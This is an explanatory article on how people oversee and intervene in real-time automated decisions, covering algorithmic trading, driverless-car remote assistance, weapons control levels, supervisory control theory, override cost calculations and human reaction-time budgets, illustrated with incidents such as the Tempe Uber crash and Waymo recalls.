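# Human intervention in real-time automated decisions, from robots to algorithmic trading

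## Where people stand in an automated decision pipeline

Human intervention in real-time automated decisions is the practice of letting a machine act at its own speed while people keep some power to direct, correct or stop it. Trading algorithms buy and sell shares within milliseconds. Driverless cars brake and steer, industrial robots move parts past workers, and some weapon systems fire on incoming missiles, all faster than a person could give the order. People set limits for these machines, approve some of their actions, respond to their requests for help, take over the controls and switch them off. Engineers have studied this division of labour in undersea vehicles, aircraft and power stations since the 1960s, and artificial intelligence researchers now use much of the same vocabulary and face most of the same problems.

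### From data to outcome

A decision pipeline is the chain that runs from sensor or market data to an effect in the world:

data → model output → decision → check → action → outcome

The data go into a model, which produces an estimate or a forecast. A further rule turns that output into a choice. For example, a model may forecast that a pedestrian will step off the kerb, and the rule then determines whether the car brakes. People often treat these two stages as one. A check compares the choice with fixed limits, the system acts, and the result comes back as new data. A point of intervention is any place in the chain where a person can change what the system does.

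Suppose a fund manager wants to buy 200,000 shares of a company, and about two million of its shares trade each day. A single order of that size would push the price up, so a trader gives it to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the exchange over the day. The trader spends a minute or two setting the highest acceptable price, the largest fraction of market volume the program may take, and the time by which it must finish. The pipeline then runs by itself. Quotes arrive from the exchange, a model forecasts how many shares will trade in the next few minutes, the program generates an order for 100 shares at a certain price, separate software checks the order against the limits, and the order goes out. One pass typically takes milliseconds or less.

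The program has to make 2,000 purchases of 100 shares each, or about one every twelve seconds over a New York trading day of six and a half hours. Even at that pace, a trader can't usefully approve each order, because its price rests on quotes that may last a fraction of a second and would already be out of date. The trader can instead watch progress against the schedule, change the limits, pause the program or cancel the remaining purchases, but generally can't undo those already made.

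Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a narrow street and meets a delivery van standing in its lane. Cameras, radar and laser scanners supply fresh readings many times a second. Onboard software labels the van and estimates whether it will move off, a planner chooses between waiting and going round, a check rules out paths that would hit something, and the brakes or steering respond, all within fractions of a second. A person is involved only if the scene is ambiguous. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, told Senator Markey's office (2026) that its cars then send a request to a remote agent, who looks at the scene and returns information or advice, such as a path round the obstacle. On average this takes "a matter of seconds". Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for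 agents abroad, so the signal's round trip takes only roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of that. Most of the remainder is the time the person needs to read the scene and respond.

A Waymo car keeps control of its own movement and, by Waymo's account, resolves most of its questions before a person answers. It can also reject the answer. In one case Waymo published, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Every operator that Senator Markey questioned claimed that its vehicles would refuse bad advice, but his office replied that a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car "casts doubt on this claim".

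Waymo uses remote assistance rather than remote driving, in which a distant person moves the vehicle directly, though a passenger might not notice the difference. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its operators may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the system then limits them to 10 miles per hour.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

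Three stock phrases describe where the person stands. With a person in the loop, the system waits for that person before acting. With a person on the loop, the system acts while the person watches and may stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody takes part while the system runs.

These phrases describe single decisions better than whole machines. The trader above is in the loop when the order starts, on the loop for the rest of the day, and out of the loop for any one purchase of 100 shares. Waymo's remote agents are harder to classify. They are not on the loop, because they do not watch the cars in case something goes wrong, and they are not quite in the loop, because the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer. But if the car can find no way past the van and stands still until somebody answers, a person is in the loop for that short time.

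Writers on weapons have drawn the divisions more finely, because so much hangs on them. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, listed five levels of human control:

1. a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack;
2. a program lists targets and a person chooses among them;
3. a program selects a target and a person must approve it;
4. a program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it;
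5. a program selects a target and attacks with no person involved.

An approval rule and a veto rule could use the same interface for the same target, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, unsure or too slow to respond, the attack goes ahead under the veto rule but not under the approval rule.

### Supervisory control

The older engineering term for this is supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines it strictly as an arrangement in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. To close the loop, the computer repeatedly measures the result, compares it with the target and corrects the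 difference without waiting for approval. The name comes from the workplace, where a supervisor gives staff general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger hurrying over and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing.

The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result. Sheridan and Hennessy described three feedback loops between these steps, each with a different delay. Small adjustments during monitoring take effect almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after an intermediate delay, and lessons reach planning only after a long one. For the trader, raising the volume cap takes seconds, cancelling the program and restarting it with new settings takes minutes,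 and a study of how far the purchase moved the price may arrive the following week.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, also divided the machine into one computer that communicates with the person in terms a person can follow and one or more others that run the task. Typically, the link between them is slow or narrow, or the first computer has to share its time among many machines, so the supervisor works from reduced information. Sheridan and Hennessy thought this unavoidable because nobody can follow every event in a complex system at once, or weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information available. The designer who chooses what appears on the screen therefore has a large influence on any later intervention.

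Their report also describes how nuclear power stations of the time divided emergencies between automatic safeguards and human operators. The safeguards responded first to extreme abnormalities, and the operators handled the follow-up. The operators managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves. This division makes sense if the gravest faults also leave the least time to respond.

Supervisory control describes a relationship, and it leaves open how much of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied a way to grade that. They separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the action) and graded each on its own, from fully manual to fully automatic. A collision alarm and a cruise control are both partial automation, but they are partial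 in different places. The alarm gathers and analyses, and leaves the braking to the driver; the cruise control works the accelerator to hold a speed that the driver has chosen. For the deciding function the scale has ten levels:

1. the computer gives no help;
2. it offers a complete set of options;
3. it narrows the options to a few;
4. it suggests one;
5. it carries out that suggestion if the person approves;
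6. it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. it acts, then always informs the person;
8. it acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. it acts, and informs the person only if the program judges that it should;
10. it decides and acts without regard to the person.

On this scale, requiring a person to approve each target is level 5, and a timed veto is level 6. The execution algorithm would score near the top for gathering, analysing and acting. Its score for deciding depends on which decision is being scored, since a person chose to buy the shares and the program chose the time and price of each purchase. The scale does not account for time, so veto windows of ten seconds and half a second both count as level 6, even though human reaction times determine whether a person can use them.

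### What "human in the loop" can mean

Companies and lawmakers tend to use "human in the loop" for nearly any arrangement that includes a person. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to sort these arrangements using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can send a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their scheme, the person is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to halt the program does not count. This gives three types of setup.

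In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries to the person, who can stop it or let it finish but cannot otherwise change what it computes. In an *endpoint action*, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. In an *involved interaction*, the program makes several real queries, perhaps with no fixed limit, and the person and program take turns doing the work.

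Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the types with a route planner. It might show the driver one route to accept or reject, show several to choose from, or involve the driver from the start in deciding when to leave, how many stops to make and what kind of road to prefer. They concede that the mathematics does not capture everything that matters to a user. For example, a planner that asks twenty yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to one that shows every combination of answers in a single list, but that list would have 2²⁰ entries, about a million.

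A setup that gives a person the final decision can also become automated in practice, with no change in its design. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor describes police in Durham, England, who had the final word on whether suspects went into custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed a risk-scoring program's recommendation. The regulator argues that a decision is in effect automated if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

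Chiodo and colleagues recommend going beyond trivial monitoring where possible, because each real query gives the person more influence and shows them something of what the program is doing. This is sensible advice for slow decisions, such as loans, but it applies poorly to decisions made at machine speed. The formal definition treats the person as an oracle that answers instantly. In practice people need time to respond, and Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient reaction time among the ways such setups fail.

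In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring any action from the employee. Its software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", because its programmers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before. The employee, who had been looking down since 6 seconds before impact, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

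Chiodo and colleagues class this as trivial monitoring, which seems a little strained, because a driver who takes the wheel replaces the program's steering as well as halting a computation. But a different label would not have helped the employee, who already had the authority and the controls to prevent the crash. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without the software's help. A driver who relied on the warning had only 0.2 seconds left, because 1.3 of the 1.5 seconds had passed before it sounded.

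### Five points of intervention

For real-time systems, it is more useful to sort interventions by what the person does and how long they have to do it. People can intervene at five main points in the pipeline.

1. *Setting limits beforehand.* Engineers, risk managers and traders fix the operating envelope, the bounds within which the system may act without asking, anything from minutes to months before it acts.
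2. *Approving single decisions.* An operator, such as a trader who meets a warning about an unusually large order, says yes or no within seconds or minutes while the system waits.
3. *Answering the machine's questions.* A remote agent or a specialist gives advice, usually within seconds or minutes, on a case that the system has passed on.
4. *Taking over the controls.* A driver, pilot or remote operator starts to steer or brake within seconds and goes on until the trouble is past.
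5. *Stopping or reversing.* An operator, a factory worker or an exchange official halts the system in seconds or minutes, and undoing what it has already done can take hours or days.

These interventions act on different parts of the pipeline. Limits apply at the check. Approval comes between the decision and the action, while an answer to a question changes the decision itself. A driver who takes over replaces both the decision and the action. A stop prevents further actions, and a reversal can change only the outcome.

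The people at these points usually have different jobs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts a single output. In systemic oversight, developers study many outputs and then retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce rules and contracts. The trader at the screen does real-time oversight. The risk manager who lowers the maximum order size on Monday does systemic oversight, and affects every order the program sends on Tuesday without seeing any of them. Legal duties of oversight can fall on any of these people or on the firm that employs them.

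## Why people are still needed, and when they make results worse

Real-time automated systems still need people because people can supply what the machine lacks: some grasp of unfamiliar situations, knowledge its sensors don't capture, a sense of what the task is for, and the authority to make certain decisions. But people also misread scenes, respond too late, and switch off working safeguards. Letting them override the machine can therefore raise or lower the number of bad outcomes, depending on a few quantities that can at least be estimated.

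### What people supply

Algorithms tend to do badly in conditions absent from their designers' data. One example came on 15 January 2015, when the Swiss National Bank, without warning, ended a cap of over three years on the franc's value against the euro. The franc rose by more than 30% within minutes. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018) examined trading on EBS, the main electronic platform for the franc, which records whether each order came from a keyboard or straight from a program. Programs did 60% of the euro–franc trading in their sample. On the day of the shock, people at keyboards were on balance still offering prices for others to trade at, while the programs of hedge funds and similar firms were on balance accepting such offers, reducing the supply when it was scarcest. Those programs' share of the price movement that reflected real information fell from almost a third to nearly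 nothing.

A fuller analysis, *Judgment Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2019), put more of the blame on programs that banks run to execute or hedge their customers' orders. One explanation it considers is that programs mostly follow rules written for normal markets, while human dealers can carry more risk and use their judgement, for example to work out that a central bank is trading. The results fit this explanation, although trading records cannot show what the dealers were thinking. But when chances to profit by changing euros into francs, francs into dollars and dollars back into euros became 100 times as frequent, neither people nor programs traded more to close the price gaps.

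In other cases the machine receives plenty of data but lacks the part it needs to interpret the rest. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry still assumes the officer is there and in charge. Waymo had finished updating the software for this by 6 November.

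Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a similar gap on the freeway. California's highway police sometimes slow traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he stayed behind the patrol car because the officer clearly didn't want anyone to pass. A Waymo car in the same position tried to pass on the shoulder. Its sensors presumably registered the patrol car, but its software couldn't infer why someone would drive that way.

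Traders meet the same difficulty when the cause of a price move is not in the price data. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Many automated systems paused when prices passed preset thresholds, and their owners had to decide whether to resume. The two US market regulators interviewed these firms for a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Because so many kinds of securities were falling together, some firms feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about and their strategies could not handle. Many withdrew from the market altogether. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. There was no catastrophe. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but it hurt the market as a whole by leaving so few buyers that some shares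 sold for a cent.

Later responses to bad news look milder. When the pandemic shook currency markets in March 2020, some of BNP Paribas's algorithms performed worse than usual, and the bank adjusted them but turned none off, according to Reuters' *People turn to algorithms to chart course in chaotic markets* (2020). After the US tariff announcements of April 2025, traders in US government bonds turned to the telephone. The DESK's *Rates traders drop e-trading in April volatility* (2025) reported that 54% of trading in that market was electronic, down five percentage points from a year earlier, while total volume rose by half. That share includes orders that people enter on a screen themselves, so it is only weak evidence about algorithms. Bloomberg Law's *Bond Trading Bots, Getting Smarter, Power Through Market Unrest* (2025) reported signs that programs trading corporate bonds, which used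 to pull back when markets were under stress, were beginning to keep trading.

A system can also perceive a situation correctly and still prioritise the wrong thing. Waymo's other November recall, over closed freeway lanes, followed incidents of this kind. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and on 18 May seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where roadworks were under way. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes, which could occur together. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would not fix the second fault. A planner that trades one hazard against another needs a weight for each, and somebody has to notice when those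 weights make a car drive at speed towards road workers.

Waymo corrected the priorities, improved the recognition of roadworks, gave remote agents more scope to help and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, days after a software update meant to reduce the problem. Nobody was hurt. Two rounds of software changes had not solved the problem, so people took the cars off freeways. California's vehicle regulator barred them from the state's freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways across the country. In late November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

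School buses caused a comparable conflict of aims. Waymo cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed its software to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. Both aims are sensible, but only staying stopped protects a child stepping off the kerb. Liu and Xu (2025) conclude more generally in *Human-controllable AI* that people must set a system's central goals and keep the final say where life is at stake.

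Some decisions are reserved for particular people, however capable the machine is. At the London Metal Exchange, only designated senior managers could decide whether a market was still orderly. In the early hours of 8 March 2022, the price of nickel passed $100,000 a tonne, more than double the previous day's close, and most of the rise took little over an hour. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, found that only fairly junior staff were on duty. Their training covered mistaken trades and rogue algorithms but no other cause of a disorderly market. Instead of alerting the senior managers, they accommodated the rise, even disabling the price bands, the exchange's automatic limits on sudden price moves.

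The exchange later suspended nickel trading for eight days and cancelled that day's trades, worth $12 billion according to Insurance Journal's *UK Watchdog Fines London Metal Exchange Over Handling of 2022 Nickel Crisis* (2025). The FCA fined it £9.2 million. The exchange pointed out that the regulator had not found that price bands could have prevented the disorder (Clifford Chance, 2025). But the FCA found that the exchange's failings let the price climb much faster than it otherwise could have, and the people on duty had removed the only control that worked automatically.

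### The ironies of automation

The night staff were in a position that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper on industrial process control. She observed that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are generally the hardest. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and several difficulties in doing this make one another worse.

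Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be an expert. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Operators can't prepare this way for an emergency. If designers chose a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

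She added that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on simulators, though simulators can cover only the faults that somebody has foreseen. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

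The nickel market fits this rather well. According to Clifford Chance, the price rise triggered the exchange's fixed band for nickel on 7 March for the first time since the band was introduced in 2018. The staff therefore had no previous experience of it being triggered.

More recent evidence on fading skill comes from medicine. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the live video. They compared procedures done without the system before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within a few months. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

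### When an override helps

A person can also overturn a correct decision by the machine. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a message to a remote agent in Michigan asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the stop arms to fold.

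Whether letting a person override the machine does more good than harm depends on how often each kind of mistake happens and how large a loss it causes. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the person catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the person wrongly overrides. Let L1 be the loss from an uncaught error, L2 the loss from a wrong override, and *d* the loss from the delay that the person adds to each decision.

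Without the person, the expected loss per decision is e·L1. With the person, it comes from errors that still get through, good decisions the person spoils, and delay.

e·(1 − h)·L1 + (1 − e)·f·L2 + d

The override therefore helps when the loss it prevents is greater than the loss it adds:

e·h·L1 > (1 − e)·f·L2 + d

Suppose a machine is wrong 1% of the time, and the person supervising it catches 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the person corrects 60 of the machine's 100 errors but spoils 198 of its 9,900 correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the person makes results worse, even if delay does no harm. Without harm from delay, intervention improves results only when an uncaught error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong override.

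The table sets L2 at 1 and *d* at zero, and keeps the same supervisor throughout.

| Machine error rate | L1 | Loss prevented | Loss added | Effect of override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0198 | harm |
| 1% | 10 | 0.0600 | 0.0198 | help |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0200 | harm |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 | help |

When the machine's error rate falls tenfold, a supervisor who used to improve results makes them worse, even with the same skill. An uncaught error must now do 33 times as much harm as a wrong override to justify keeping the supervisor. If Bainbridge is right, the supervisor's skill also declines, because a better machine gives them less practice.

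Delay alone can cancel the benefit of an override, because it affects every decision, including the 99% that were right. In the second row the net gain is about 0.04, so the override stops helping once the delay does more than 4% as much harm as a wrong override. A veto avoids the delay, but then *h* includes only the errors that the person catches in time.

The formula makes two assumptions that are not quite true: that the person always replaces a wrong action with the right one, and that *h* and *f* stay the same from case to case. People do better on some kinds of case than others, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers *h*. The result also depends on which decisions reach the person. If a system refers only its doubtful cases, and is wrong in 20% of them, the same supervisor prevents a loss of 0.12 and adds one of 0.016, and so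 helps even when both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

Sheridan and Parasuraman published a more general version of this reasoning in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). They asked whether a person or an automatic device should detect a fault. Their criterion is which has the better expected value, calculated from the probability of a fault, each candidate's rates of missed faults and false alarms, and the gain or loss from each outcome. In their terms, *e* is the probability of a fault, 1 − *h* is the person's miss rate and *f* is the person's false alarm rate. Apart from the delay, the override test is the special case in which the alternative to the person is having no detector, so that every fault is missed and there are no false alarms. Their version is the one to use for choosing between a human supervisor and a second automatic check.

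### Where the machine takes precedence

Engineers and regulators have given machines precedence over people in keeping aircraft from hitting the ground or each other, because people proved slower or less dependable in the last few seconds. This is among the highest-risk operations, yet Liu and Xu would have AI only support human decisions in every high-risk operation.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is about to become unavoidable and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. Fighter pilots fly into the ground mainly because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. Older systems gave warnings, which are useless to an unconscious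 pilot. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student blacked out in a turn and his aircraft went into a supersonic dive. His instructor radioed him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew it home.

Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, which keeps wrong interventions rare, and the pilot can still override it. This is the override test with the roles reversed, because the machine corrects the person and its designers work hard to keep *f* small.

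Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns of other aircraft. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their TCAS units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working two screens alone, noticed late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

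The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The German investigators found that the international rules on whether to follow TCAS or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. One reason for the rule is that TCAS has fresher data than a controller's radar screen. Another is that the two manoeuvres are safe only as a pair, so a person who overrides one of them, however sensibly, can cause a collision.

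### People and AI in combination

To study how people and AI perform together in general, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions.

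People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people identifying birds were evidently better at judging when to distrust the AI than those reading hotel reviews.

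These experiments used far weaker systems than today's. The average describes the systems of that time, but the pattern gives some reason to expect that people's corrections will help in fewer tasks as systems get stronger. Later studies have had mixed results. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors worked through decisions about how to manage patients. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. Zöller and colleagues, in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), pooled the separate diagnoses of doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only models, largely because doctors and models made different mistakes.

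In that second study, each doctor gave an independent opinion, and a formula combined the doctors' opinions with the machines' answers. No doctor reviewed or overrode a machine's answer. This avoids much of the trouble with overrides, since nobody has to guess when the machine is wrong, but it requires a human opinion on every case. In the first study, the doctors who had GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case than the others, a delay few real-time systems could allow.

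## How long a person needs and how long the system allows

An intervention works only if it takes effect before the harm happens. Seven delays come first, and their sum has to be shorter than the time to harm:

alert + transmission + noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + effect < time to harm

- *Alert*: software takes time to detect a problem and warn somebody.
- *Transmission*: the warning or the video travels to the person, and the command travels back.
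- *Noticing*: the person looks up from whatever they were doing.
- *Understanding*: the person works out what is going wrong.
- *Choosing*: the person picks a response.
- *Acting*: the person presses a button, types a command or turns a wheel.
- *Effect*: the action takes time to work, as when brakes slow a car.

The time budget is the time to harm minus the last of these delays, because a driver who brakes one metre before an obstacle has acted too late. The other six delays have to fit within that budget. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software sounded its warning only 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone to notice, understand, choose and act, let alone stop the car.

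If the sum averages eight seconds and the time to harm is ten, the person still intervenes too late whenever the sum exceeds ten. A system that depends on human intervention therefore has to allow for slow responses and bad connections as well as typical ones.

### Reaction time and Hick's law

Reacting to a signal is among the quickest parts of a human intervention, and psychologists have measured it since the nineteenth century. In a simple reaction test, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on, which typically takes about 0.2 seconds. In a choice reaction test, each of several possible signals requires a different response, and the person takes longer. The German psychologist Julius Merkel reported in 1885 that people took about 0.19 seconds with one possible signal, 0.32 with two, 0.43 with four and 0.60 with eight.

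In the early 1950s William Edmund Hick and Ray Hyman turned this pattern into what psychologists now call Hick's law. For *n* equally likely options, the time to respond is

T = a + b·log₂(n)

where *a* is the time with a single option and *b* is the extra time for each doubling of the options. Merkel's figures fit this fairly well with *a* at 0.18 seconds and *b* at 0.14. Going from four options to eight therefore costs about as much as going from eight to sixteen.

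The law describes quick responses to familiar signals, but operators rarely have such an easy task. By this formula, doubling the number of buttons on a trader's screen adds about a seventh of a second. An alert that the trader doesn't understand can add many seconds, so designers who want quicker interventions have more to gain from clear alerts than from fewer buttons.

Even experts need time to recognise a threat. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites research that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, the paper estimates, people need at least about one second to notice such a cue and physically react. That is five times the simple reaction time, and it applies only to someone who is paying attention. A driver who has been reading while the car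 drives itself needs several seconds to take over.

### Fifteen seconds on a trading desk

European rules for algorithmic trading set a time limit in seconds for only one of the seven delays. Article 16 of RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires a firm to have all its algorithmic trading monitored in real time by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team. The firm's software must generate an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", which the article does not define in seconds.

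Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second. If the alert takes the full five seconds to arrive, the algorithm will have sent 5,000 orders. If the trader then needs ten seconds to read the alert, work out which program is at fault and stop it, the total reaches 15,000. A kill switch, which cancels a program's pending orders at once, helps the trader act faster but doesn't help them notice or understand the problem sooner.

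The same fifteen seconds would hardly matter for a slower program. An execution algorithm that spreads a purchase over the day, sending an order about every twelve seconds, would send only one or two more orders before the trader stopped it.

Harm in trading usually accumulates, whereas a car crash happens at one moment. The time to harm in trading is the loss the firm can bear divided by the loss per second. If each of the 1,000 orders a second loses $10 on average, the firm loses $10,000 a second and reaches a limit of $1 million after 100 seconds, which gives the trader plenty of time. If each order loses $100, the firm reaches its limit after ten seconds, five seconds before the trader stops the program.

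An instant alert would save at most five of the fifteen seconds. Capping the algorithm at 100 orders a second would cut the total from 15,000 orders to 1,500 and make the time to harm ten times as long, without any change to the trader or the alert software.

Traders may also see events late or in the wrong order. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots how long the whole market took to learn of trades on American exchanges during half a second of an otherwise ordinary day. Trades that happened one after another sometimes reached the public record at the same instant, so a person watching that record could not have told from their arrival which trade started a price move.

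### Half a second on the road

Transmission takes a larger share of the time when a person drives a vehicle remotely. If a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour and signals take 250 milliseconds each way, the driver sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and the car receives each command a quarter of a second late. The two delays add up to half a second, during which the car moves about 6.7 metres.

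Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. A driver in the car who takes one second to react travels 13.4 metres before braking. On a dry road, with the car slowing by 7 metres per second every second, braking takes another 12.8 metres, so the car stops nearly four metres short of the pedestrian. A remote driver who reacts just as quickly starts braking 6.7 metres later and hits the pedestrian at about 14 miles per hour.

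The vehicle itself can add a delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a road test of a remotely driven vehicle in which the steering took up to 750 milliseconds to follow the driver's command. Most of that delay came from the vehicle's control system and steering mechanism. The researchers judged the system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour, a speed at which the vehicle moves about four metres in 750 milliseconds.

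A slower vehicle travels less far during every delay. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, proposed an algorithm that lowers a remotely driven car's speed to compensate for latency. He calculated its effect on a route through Ingolstadt, Germany, where the mobile network had a round-trip time of 55 milliseconds. He added 125 milliseconds for sensors and actuators and 20 for lost data, for a total of 200. The algorithm reduced the speed to 42 kilometres per hour, only about 3 below an ordinary drive. The calculation assumed ideal conditions, and Neumeier noted that it still needed testing on real roads.

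### What the driverless-vehicle companies reported

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies for the average and worst latency between their vehicles and their remote staff. His office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The round-trip times in the table are sums of the one-way figures.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Typical round trip | Worst one-way latency |
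|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 300 ms | no figure |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | 500 ms | no figure |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | no figure |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 380 ms | no figure |
| Zoox | no figure | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | no figure | – | no figure |
| Tesla | no figure | – | no figure |

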